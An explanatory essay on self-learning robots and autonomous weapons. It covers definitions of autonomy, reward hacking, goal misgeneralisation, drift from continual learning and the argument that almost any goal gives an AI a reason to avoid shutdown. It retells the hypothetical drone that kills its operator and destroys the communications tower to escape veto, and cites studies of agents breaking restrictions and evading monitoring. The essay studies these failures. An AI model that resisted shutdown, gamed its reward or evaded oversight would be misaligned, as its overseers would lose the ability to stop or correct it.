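# Whether self-learning robots could go rogue, and what governments risk when they fund autonomous weapons

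## What self-learning robots and autonomous weapons are

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further action by a human operator. A self-learning robot is a machine that acquires some of its behaviour through training instead of from rules written by an engineer. The popular phrase "killer robots" conflates the two, but many autonomous weapons don't learn, and most robots that learn are unarmed. The distinction is necessary for judging whether a learning machine could come to act against its commanders' intentions, and whether public money for autonomous weapons makes that more likely.

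Simple weapons that act on their own have existed for decades. Newer ones use AI to recognise their targets. *'A moral red line'?*, an AFP report in Arab News, says these were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, though analysts had noted that Russia had used them in Ukraine and the United States had used them in Iran.

### Autonomy by function

Specialists treat autonomy as a property of particular functions. A weapon, or the people behind it, must navigate to an area, identify what the sensors have detected, select an object to attack and engage it. Software can take over any of these functions while people keep the others. A drone that flies itself but fires only on a person's command is autonomous only in its navigation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and engaging the "critical functions", and its *Autonomous weapons* (2021) warned that designers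 could make both functions autonomous in any weapon system.

Even target selection is partly human work. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how the work is usually divided. Before launch, people choose a category of target and write a target profile, a generalised description that might consist of a radar signal, a heat pattern or a shape. After launch, the weapon searches its area and "selects" a target by finding sensor readings that match the profile. Sari reports that the field's working assumption is that these weapons do not define their own target sets.

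One machine can also run at several levels of autonomy. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning a person who watches and can step in. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every attack, which puts the person "in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes from cases like this that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its engineering.

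### How a robot learns

At each moment, a robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and produces an action, such as a command to a motor. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An engineer can write this rule by hand, for example by programming the robot to push with its left leg if its body tilts more than five degrees to the left. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training.

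In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and record what the robot senses and what they do at each step. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's output for each recorded observation is close to the human's action. Nobody has to define success, but the robot has little guidance in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a reward, a score that the engineers attach to outcomes. The robot tries actions, usually in simulation and often millions of times, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more probable. In the standard notation the policy π gives the probability of each action for a given observation, and training looks for the π with the highest expected value of

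r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. For a walking robot the reward might be the distance covered, minus a small penalty for energy and a large one for falling over. Nothing else that the engineers know or want about walking enters the sum. Training pushes the robot towards whatever gait scores best.

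A third approach controls the robot with a language model, a network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. In some systems, the model takes a request ("clear the table") and a description of the scene and writes a list of steps, which separate controllers carry out. In others, a single network turns the camera image and the request directly into motor commands. In both cases, the robot's behaviour depends on the words someone gives it during use as well as on its training.

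### When the learning happens

Machines acquire most of their learned behaviour in training rather than while they work, although the term "self-learning" suggests otherwise. Developers commonly finish the training, fix the weights and test the result before installing it. They may also retrain a whole fleet from time to time, using recordings the machines send back to train a new version, which is then installed on every machine. Each machine's policy stays the same between updates.

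When a machine learns after activation, its weights change while it is in use, so its policy at the end of a mission is no longer the one that the testers examined. A machine can respond to new situations without this kind of learning. A robot with fixed weights still reacts to an obstacle it has never met, and a language model with fixed weights can take in a new instruction halfway through a task.

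When public descriptions of fielded weapons mention learning at all, they describe learning that ends before launch. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the example of the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. In its automatic recognition mode, the software learns the characteristics of target types before the strike, then compares the camera's image with those stored characteristics in flight. U.S. policy also allows for retraining between missions. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and later changes to a system require new tests.

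Evidence of weapons that learn after activation is much thinner. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's draft from December, asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This shows that diplomats thought the possibility worth guarding against, but not that anyone has fielded such a weapon, and neither Sari nor Just Security describes one. Public information is limited, however. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that it does not always establish even how far humans took part in a particular attack. Learning after activation is probably rare or absent among weapons now in service, but there is real uncertainty about programmes that governments keep secret.

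### Two official definitions

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The distinction matters because many autonomous weapons need special high-level approval. All autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this standard does not require a person to approve each engagement.

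In the Directive, a "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular column of tanks has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends it to find tanks of a given model has left the selection to the machine. The Directive may soon change, since a 2026 White House memorandum told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

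The second definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, a body of states that works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 the Group agreed a non-binding report, and Sari quotes its paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The paragraph defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. The combination must be "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with deadly effect, without a human operator stepping in.

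The two definitions agree more than their wording suggests. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the Group's Chair recorded how states understood paragraph 25 shortly before they adopted it. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, a human has selected the targets. If they have named only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. The American definition makes almost exactly the same distinction. Neither definition mentions learning or artificial intelligence.

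The UN and American texts differ on whether intention matters. The Chair stated that "is capable of" applies to the whole UN formula, and that the Group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The American class of semi-autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon "is intended" to do. A drone that could select its own targets, but that an army uses only against targets a person has picked, can therefore count as semi-autonomous under the American Directive and would probably fall within the UN text. The Directive also covers non-lethal force, while paragraph 25 starts from weapons able to kill.

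Sari also argues that the UN wording may make it impossible, in some cases, to determine in advance where a weapon system begins and ends. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which tied each part to the working of the weapon. Components that merely operate together could include a distant sensor or an analysis program that feeds data to a weapon one day and has nothing to do with it the next. The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

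### Four weapons as tests

A landmine is the simplest case of force without a human decision at the moment of use. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists mines among the older weapons that, once activated, operate autonomously by means of a trigger. In the ICRC's terms, a mine's target profile is a weight on a plate, which a child can match as well as a soldier. The Directive excludes mines from its scope. The main sentence of paragraph 25 does not, but whether it covers them is debatable because a pressure plate may not "identify" or "select" anything. This question matters less than it otherwise would because mines already have their own rules under the 1980 convention.

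The American Phalanx, an automatic warship gun in service since 1980, is a clearer case. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. It meets both definitions, including the UN requirement of lethal capability, because guns of this type can engage crewed aircraft as well as missiles. Where a sailor can interrupt it, the Directive classes it as operator-supervised. Phalanx does not need to learn anything to do this. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that weapons of this kind have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, which makes it easier for an operator to understand what might set them off.

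A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. Loitering munitions differ in how autonomous they are. Operators can launch Israel's Harpy without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, dives on a match and aborts if the radar goes silent. Both definitions cover the Harpy, because people choose the class of target and the weapon finds a member of that class. A signal library requires no machine learning. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, also a loitering munition, were largely under a human pilot's control until the final dive, which makes them semi-autonomous weapons under the Directive.

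Switchblade's final dive resembles the fourth case, the drone that a human aims and software guides for the last seconds. The Directive lists such terminal guidance as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The UN text appears to leave it out for the same reason. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while onboard computer vision could identify and prioritise targets and keep a drone on course after it lost its radio link. Computer vision of this kind is usually trained. A weapon can therefore contain a learned policy and still leave target selection to a person, while Phalanx can select targets without having learned anything.

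This category becomes harder to apply when time passes between the human's choice and the strike. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm that a brigade launches against a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the Directive does not make clear whether they may hunt the tanks one by one. Ireland's delegate raised the same concern about paragraph 25 on 31 August 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), saying that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels.

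It can also be unclear whether a person or the software chose the target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation which found that human operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software then selected a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. The wreckage contained a computer and what appeared to be visual-recognition software, but the classification depends on what the operators had decided before the drone arrived. If they had chosen the station as the target, the software only refined the aim, but if they meant the drone to find something worth hitting once it got there, the software selected the target.

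## What it means for a machine to go rogue

A machine goes rogue when it acts against the intentions of the humans responsible for it, and a highly autonomous weapon may never do so. Even if software alone picked out the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, the drone did not necessarily go rogue, because its operators may have wanted it to find a target there. People also use "going rogue" for at least five different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

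### Five senses

In a malfunction, some part of the machine doesn't work as it should. A sensor ices over, a program confuses two units of measurement, or a learned recogniser mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Neither the designers nor the operators intend this, and the machine isn't pursuing some other goal. People can usually regain control by switching the machine off and repairing it, but it may already have hit someone. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate "pure malfunctions" from cases where a system has the wrong objective in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a review from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They think pure malfunctions might still occur even if researchers learned to give machines the right objectives, because they are hard to rule out in advance.

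A machine can also work perfectly but pursue its makers' objective in a way nobody wanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) gives a human example. A delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel in a day, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan the code, keep the parcel and still earn the bonus. Robots can exploit a reward in the same way, since it measures only what the engineers wrote into it. The behaviour fits the wording of the engineers' instruction but violates its purpose, and usually the commander's intentions too. The engineers can correct the reward and retrain the machine if someone notices the problem and can still recall the machine.

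Even when the reward is correct, training can leave a machine with a different objective. Suppose engineers reward a patrol robot for reaching intruders, but in every training run the intruder comes in by the north gate. The robot may learn to go to the north gate instead. It would earn full reward in training, then drive away from an intruder at the south gate. This behaviour also violates the engineers' intentions, even though they specified the reward correctly. Operators can stop this robot as easily as any other once they see what it is doing. Correcting its objective is harder, because nobody can simply read an objective off a network's weights.

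A machine that resists correction or shutdown violates the intentions of whoever is supervising it at the time. Staying on is useful for almost any task, because a machine that is switched off can't finish, so a machine can resist without anything like a fear of death. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes self-preservation in AI models as protecting the model's continuity "for the successful completion of its objective". A machine is resisting when its own policy produces actions that prevent a command from working. A drone that misses an abort command because of jamming is not resisting, since only its radio link has failed. When a drone does resist, control is hard to regain by ordinary means, and people may have to shoot it down or wait for its fuel to run out.

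A hijacked machine carries out the hijacker's intentions instead of its rightful commander's, so someone is still in control of it. Stix and colleagues found that in the defence sector "loss of control" can mean an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. The commander can regain control by shutting the intruder out. This may be quick if the intruder has only taken over a radio link, and slow if he has altered the software on every machine. Hijacking doesn't depend on learning, but a robot that takes its orders through a language model gives an attacker another way in, because anyone who can get text or speech to the model may be able to steer it.

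### What counts as losing control

Scholars and legislators more often speak of "loss of control", but the definitions that Stix and colleagues reviewed differ on how capable the machine must be and on whether humans can recover control. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI scientists, the term covers systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This can happen because a system undermines its supervision, or because people gradually hand control over. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the loss may be reversible. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any system that behaves contrary to its programming or beyond the scope its designers intended, which would cover nearly every malfunction.

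Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead, ranked by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm, but too little economic damage for the U.S. government to treat it as national in scale. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The review offers these boundaries as rough guides. A drone that killed a dozen people by mistake would probably count as a deviation, because the scale measures danger to whole nations.

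*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control without considering recovery. It studies AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the operator has authorised when the world is in state s. A loss of control occurs if, at some step t, the agent takes an action outside A(sₜ), the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The definition therefore excludes forbidden plans and blocked attempts.

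Their experiments show how broad this definition is. Ying and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, ran five language models through simulated jobs such as sorting a mailbox, where deleting messages was forbidden. In some runs, they replaced the record of earlier steps with a summary that left out the restrictions. When a forbidden action was also available, the rate of violations reached 55% in one set of jobs and 62% in another. It fell to zero when the researchers put the restrictions back. The models were still doing a legitimate task without the rule in front of them, and had not acquired a new objective. Because the researchers removed the rules deliberately, these rates don't measure how often agents lose them in practice. But this definition counts deleting emails as a loss of control even if someone could restore them from a backup, and it puts that in the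 same category as launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

Huang and colleagues use a far narrower meaning, in which a system operates durably beyond effective human control "rather than merely fail". They score a model on misaligned motive (M), the capability to do harm (C) and the ability to evade monitoring (E), and combine the scores as

M × C × E

so a zero on any factor makes the result zero. Across 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model completed a harmful task unnoticed in simulated scenarios. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the researchers built the scenarios from the same ingredients as the score. The multiplication also excludes two of the five senses. A broken weapon has no misaligned motive and a hijacked one doesn't need any, so neither would register.

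Experiments also differ in what they measure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that some studies count effects on the outside world, others count blocked attempts, and others test only whether a model can escape its container. Their rates therefore can't be compared directly.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, we always have to ask who has lost control, and at what level. If a driver steals a truckload of parcels, the driver is in control but the delivery company is not. Likewise, a hijacker can be in control when a commander is not. If a truck skids off the road, the driver has lost control of it, but the company may still deliver the goods with another truck. The paper also lists lethal autonomous weapons among the ways AI can end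 a person's ability to set goals, which has the odd consequence that a weapon that works exactly as intended causes a loss of control for the person it kills.

For judging weapons, the most useful definition of "going rogue" is that humans cannot direct or stop a system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Wider definitions make it too easy to confuse this with an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. For example, an automatic warship gun might fire on a friendly aircraft because its radar has misjudged the aircraft's course. If the gun stops when a sailor presses the stop button, the crew still has control of it, even if the aircraft is lost. If the sailor is too slow, the navy can still switch off its other guns of the same type. Control can also be lost for a time without any engagement, as when a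 drone fails to respond to a recall order and circles over empty sea until its fuel runs out.

A weapon that carries out a commander's unlawful order has not gone rogue. If he sends it to attack a crowded market and it does so, he intended the engagement and had control of the weapon throughout. Chin and colleagues point out that control does not imply the "goodness" of goals. His government may not have wanted the attack, but in that case the commander has gone rogue, not the machine. A machine that refused the order would have gone rogue in the sense that it acted against his intentions, even though refusing was the right thing to do.

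### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story of a rogue weapon comes from a London conference in May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go" or "no-go". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) reproduces the organisers' summary of his talk. Hamilton said that the drone "got its points by killing that threat" and that the operator sometimes told it not to, so in the simulation it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

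None of this had happened. According to PolitiFact, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the event, updated its summary on 2 June with a correction from Hamilton, who said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Navy Times (2023) quoted an Air Force spokesperson who also denied that any such test had taken place. The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure, wholly virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida. That is a fair caution about official denials, but the only person who had described the test had withdrawn his account, so the story is not evidence that any machine has behaved this way.

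It does illustrate a badly chosen reward. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 70. A drone that kills the operator first scores 100, because nobody is left to forbid the three strikes. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores only 50, and obedience becomes the better policy. But there is no deduction for destroying the tower, so a drone that does that first still scores 100.

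The drone in this story pursues only the objective its trainers gave it, but in a way nobody wanted, and it resists correction because resistance earns points. It hasn't malfunctioned or been hijacked. With the tower gone, the humans can't direct the drone or stop it by radio, so unless they can intervene some other way, they have also lost control of it in the narrow sense.

The calculation assumes that the drone may fire unless the operator forbids it. If it could fire only after receiving a "go", killing the operator would reduce its later score to zero, and training would favour keeping both the operator and the tower intact. The calculation also assumes that the simulation lets the drone attack its own side, so that it can learn during training that doing so raises its score. The War Zone raised similar doubts at the time, asking whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters and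 why its makers had relied on lost points instead of making such attacks impossible. Hamilton was right that the outcome is plausible for a drone with this reward and no such barriers, but a competent designer could prevent it in several ways.

### The argument about public money

The case for worrying about state funding of weapons that learn has four premises:

1. Training can give a machine behaviour that its makers did not intend.
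2. Testing and supervision will not reliably catch that behaviour.
3. The harm can exceed that of an ordinary weapon accident.
4. State funding, as governments now spend it, makes the first three more likely.

Therefore, states should attach precautions to the money.

These premises support the conclusion only if they are true of the same kind of failure. Someone could easily defend the claim about training with a camera that mistakes a bus for a launcher, and the claim about harm with a fleet that blocks every attempt to shut it down. But these examples don't show that a machine with the first failure is likely to develop the second.

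The claim about training is true in a weak form if a learned recogniser can malfunction. The stronger form requires a machine that pursues its given objective in an unwanted way or has acquired a different objective. A machine's resistance supports the claim only if training produced that resistance, as in Hamilton's story. Hijackings and broken sensors don't support it, because they can also happen to machines that have never learned anything.

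Testing is most likely to miss an acquired objective, because the machine can perform perfectly until conditions change. Supervision can fail for more ordinary reasons. An operator with two seconds to veto a drone's dive may miss any kind of error, so the second premise doesn't depend on machines resisting shutdown. But resistance would make that premise much stronger, because noticing an error would no longer be enough to stop the machine.

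Faulty shells and misdirected bombs already kill people, so the claim about harm must explain why a learning machine's failure would spread further or last longer. It might spread further because every copy of a system can share the same defect, called a common fault, which can make many copies fail together. Malfunctions, bad rewards and acquired objectives can all be common faults, and a hijacker who gets into one copy may be able to get into the rest. The harm might last longer if the machine resisted shutdown after people had noticed the problem. The claim can therefore be true even if no machine resists shutdown, though its most extreme versions require resistance.

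Whether government funding makes autonomous weapons more likely to go rogue is a question of cause and effect, and it doesn't change what "going rogue" means. Answering it requires a comparison with what would happen if governments withheld the money or spent it differently. The same budget could pay for better testing, which would lower the risk, and for larger fleets, which could raise it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if precautions would reduce the risk enough to be worth taking. Hijacking and ordinary malfunction give a state reasons to attach conditions to its funding whether or not machines acquire objectives of their own. Precautions against going rogue would not prevent an unlawful attack, though, because a reliable weapon will carry out an unlawful order just as it would a lawful one.

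## How learning can produce behaviour nobody intended

The argument for attaching precautions to public funding starts from the claim that training can give a machine behaviour its makers did not intend. The stronger form of this claim, that a machine can become skilled at something other than what its makers wanted, is the one that needs evidence. Researchers have produced that result repeatedly in simulation and, in 2025 and 2026, on physical robot arms. Some AI models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but what those tests show is much less clear.

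### A reward that misses the aim

A reward counts only what engineers can measure, so training can favour a policy that raises the measurement without producing the outcome they wanted. In an invented example, engineers train an interceptor, a small drone meant to knock down attacking drones, and give it 1 point for each hit its sensor records. The sensor registers an impact but not what was hit. In a typical simulated mission, chasing the real attackers, which dodge, yields 6 points, while chasing the decoys they release, which fly straight, yields 9, so training favours chasing decoys. A better camera would not help, because the policy must already tell decoys from attackers to chase the decoys. Deducting half a point for each decoy hit would lower that policy's score to 4.5, so chasing attackers would score higher, but the engineers can do this only for the kinds of decoy they have thought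 to simulate.

The classic experiment used a speedboat racing video game that also offered bonus points. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described how a program they had trained on the game drove the boat in loops to collect bonus points instead of finishing the course. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), written for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation to warn militaries about reinforcement learning, recounts this case and another from 2017. In the second, a program learned to get its game character killed so that it would stay on the first level, where it had found a way to earn more points.

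A game keeps score automatically, but a robot in a kitchen has no score, and it is hard to write a formula that recognises a finished task in camera images. Engineers increasingly use a reward model, a neural network that rates the robot's performance from video. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on such ratings raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. However, *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models as judges of robot video and found that their accuracy varied widely across robots and scenes. It warns that even small mistakes in the reward can affect what a robot learns.

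Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, showed how such a mistake can grow. They trained a robot arm in simulation to open a middle drawer while the drawer above it stood partly open. In some training runs the reward came from Robometer, a published reward model, and in others it came from the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

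| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's ratings | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer ratings | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's ratings improved the arm's success rate at the task but also nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed this side effect.

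The cause lies in what the wrong drawer competes with. Most of the arm's failures achieved little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as success. Engineers commonly penalise a policy for moving far from where it started. Under such a penalty, the best policy gives each outcome x a new probability

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for the outcome and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Suppose the arm fumbles 70% of the time for a reward of 0.1, opens the wrong drawer 15% of the time for 0.6, and opens the right one 15% of the time for 0.7. With β = 0.5, training cuts fumbling to about 44%, but raises the wrong drawer to 25% and the right one to 31%. The reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly, and the wrong drawer still becomes more common.

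Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task Robometer would make worse. In that arrangement, the share of runs in which the arm stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, and it didn't rise in the other two. They also found a fix, which was to redraw the images with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, so that moving those objects earned no reward. The arm still failed at least four times in five under every reward, so the experiment is better evidence of how training goes wrong than of what a highly capable robot would do.

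### A wrong goal that fits the training data

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour, as with the patrol robot that learned to go to the north gate. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a machine scoring badly, in new conditions, on the reward used in training while still acting capably, as though it were maximising some other reward. A patrol robot fits this definition if it still avoids every wall on its way to the wrong gate, but not if it has lost that skill and drives into a wall.

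A classic experiment used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points. In training, it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it after training, the character generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Running to the end had always led to the coin in training, so the character earned the same score whichever of the two goals it learned. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

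A second game is relevant to the question of shutdown. The program earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means of earning points. The researchers inferred these goals from behaviour, and they acknowledge that other goals could sometimes explain it.

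Better foresight helps more capable machines avoid clumsy failures, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that it can also make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the machine plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Changing what training optimises may help more. Training usually maximises the average score. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred, a policy that always runs right loses only about 1% of the average, and training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score in the same level. A policy that ignores the coin has a very large regret in the unusual level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately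 maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In tests on simple grid games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have shown a similar fault. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a real arm controlled by π0, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. During training, each of two instructions always came with its own camera position. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the arm tended to do the job that matched the camera position instead of the one they had asked for, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and removed the fault.

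In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test by training a real two-armed robot to place a cup on the left or right as instructed. In the demonstrations, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with "left", and a green cup with no towel always went with "right". One control model always succeeded when these cues matched the instruction, but always followed the cues when they didn't. A related model trained on the same demonstrations followed the cues in 27.5% of such trials, so the severity of the fault depends on more than the data. A training method that made the visual cues less reliable removed the fault from both models on the real robot. It worked less consistently in simulation, where one of three training runs with a newer version of π0 produced a model that still followed the cue about 90% of the time.

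These experimenters built the misleading pattern into the data on purpose, so their failure rates do not measure how often it arises by accident. But such patterns do occur in ordinary robot data. Xing and colleagues found that a widely used collection of more than a million robot recordings consists of separate clusters, each with its own scenes and tasks. When they asked three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task from a different cluster. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports another real-robot test, in which an arm chose how to pull out a book partly by the colour of the background, which made the book on top fall. The arm succeeded 44% of the time, and 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

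Whether a robot arm that follows a towel has a "goal" is debatable. It learned by imitation, without a reward, and may have only an association between a picture and a movement. The difference might not matter to a commander. Suppose a drone had learned to attack whatever was parked beside a certain kind of road, because every launcher in its training images stood beside one. It would fly towards a school bus parked there as smoothly as it would towards a launcher.

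### Drift through learning after activation

When a robot keeps learning after activation, each change to its weights depends mainly on recent experience, but the same weights also store what it learned earlier. A limit that has not mattered lately can therefore weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose a warehouse robot learned in training to slow down near people, then spends months on night shifts in an empty building, where slowing down only lowers its score. Its updates may make it move faster everywhere, including near people.

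Some civilian robots learn this way. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that share a policy, which developers update from the robots' experience in use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the same approach with 96 robots, which can run different versions of the policy as learning proceeds. There is very little evidence that weapons learn this way, so what follows applies mainly to weapons that states might fund in future.

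Safety researchers usually express a limit on a robot's behaviour as a second score, called a cost. The robot must maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a threshold. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated robots could keep to such limits as conditions changed. Two robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored their legs, and an arm had to handle objects without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to keep the robots within the limits while preserving their earlier skills. The test was easier than reality in some ways, because the learning program had information about when conditions changed and the limits only had to hold on average.

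Robots are getting better at retaining skills. *ACCRUE* (2026) trained two robot models on one task after another and reports forgetting scores of 0.53 and 0.63 with the usual method of replaying old experience, against about 0.04 with a new method. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) held forgetting below 5% in simulation, but still recommends independent tests after every update and a way to return to the previous version. But *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, notes that a robot can retain its performance on a task without remaining safe.

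One way to preserve a limit on a robot's behaviour as it keeps learning is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, object that a strong enough reward can outweigh any such penalty. They instead calculate a region of weights within which every policy provably avoids a list of forbidden actions, and move the weights back inside that region after each update. This gives a guarantee, but they have tested it only in small grid games. Somebody also has to specify the forbidden actions for every relevant situation, which is much harder on a battlefield than in a game where the danger is a hole in a frozen lake.

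AI agents that learn from their own output can drift too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that language models became less safe after training on material they had generated themselves, even when it contained nothing explicitly harmful. Agents also became less safe as they accumulated memories, which can happen without any change to their weights. *SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark, argues that comparing agents before and after learning doesn't show that the learning caused the failures, because they could have arisen by chance. There is good evidence that drift is possible, but most of it comes from simulation and software. Retraining between missions can weaken a limit on behaviour in the same way, though testers can then examine the new version before anyone uses it.

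### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

None of these failures involves a machine that resists correction. The argument that machines might do so is older than the experiments. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system built to pursue almost any goal would tend to protect itself, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It goes as follows:

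1. The machine chooses actions by how much reward it expects them to bring.
2. It expects less reward if someone switches it off before it has finished.
3. It has some action that makes being switched off less likely.
4. If that action costs less than the reward it would save, the machine will take it.

Let V be the reward the machine expects from continuing to run, p the amount by which interfering with its shutdown lowers the probability of shutdown, and c the reward it gives up by interfering. The machine interferes if pV > c. Cheng Siong Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals combined with access to tools and awareness of the situation.

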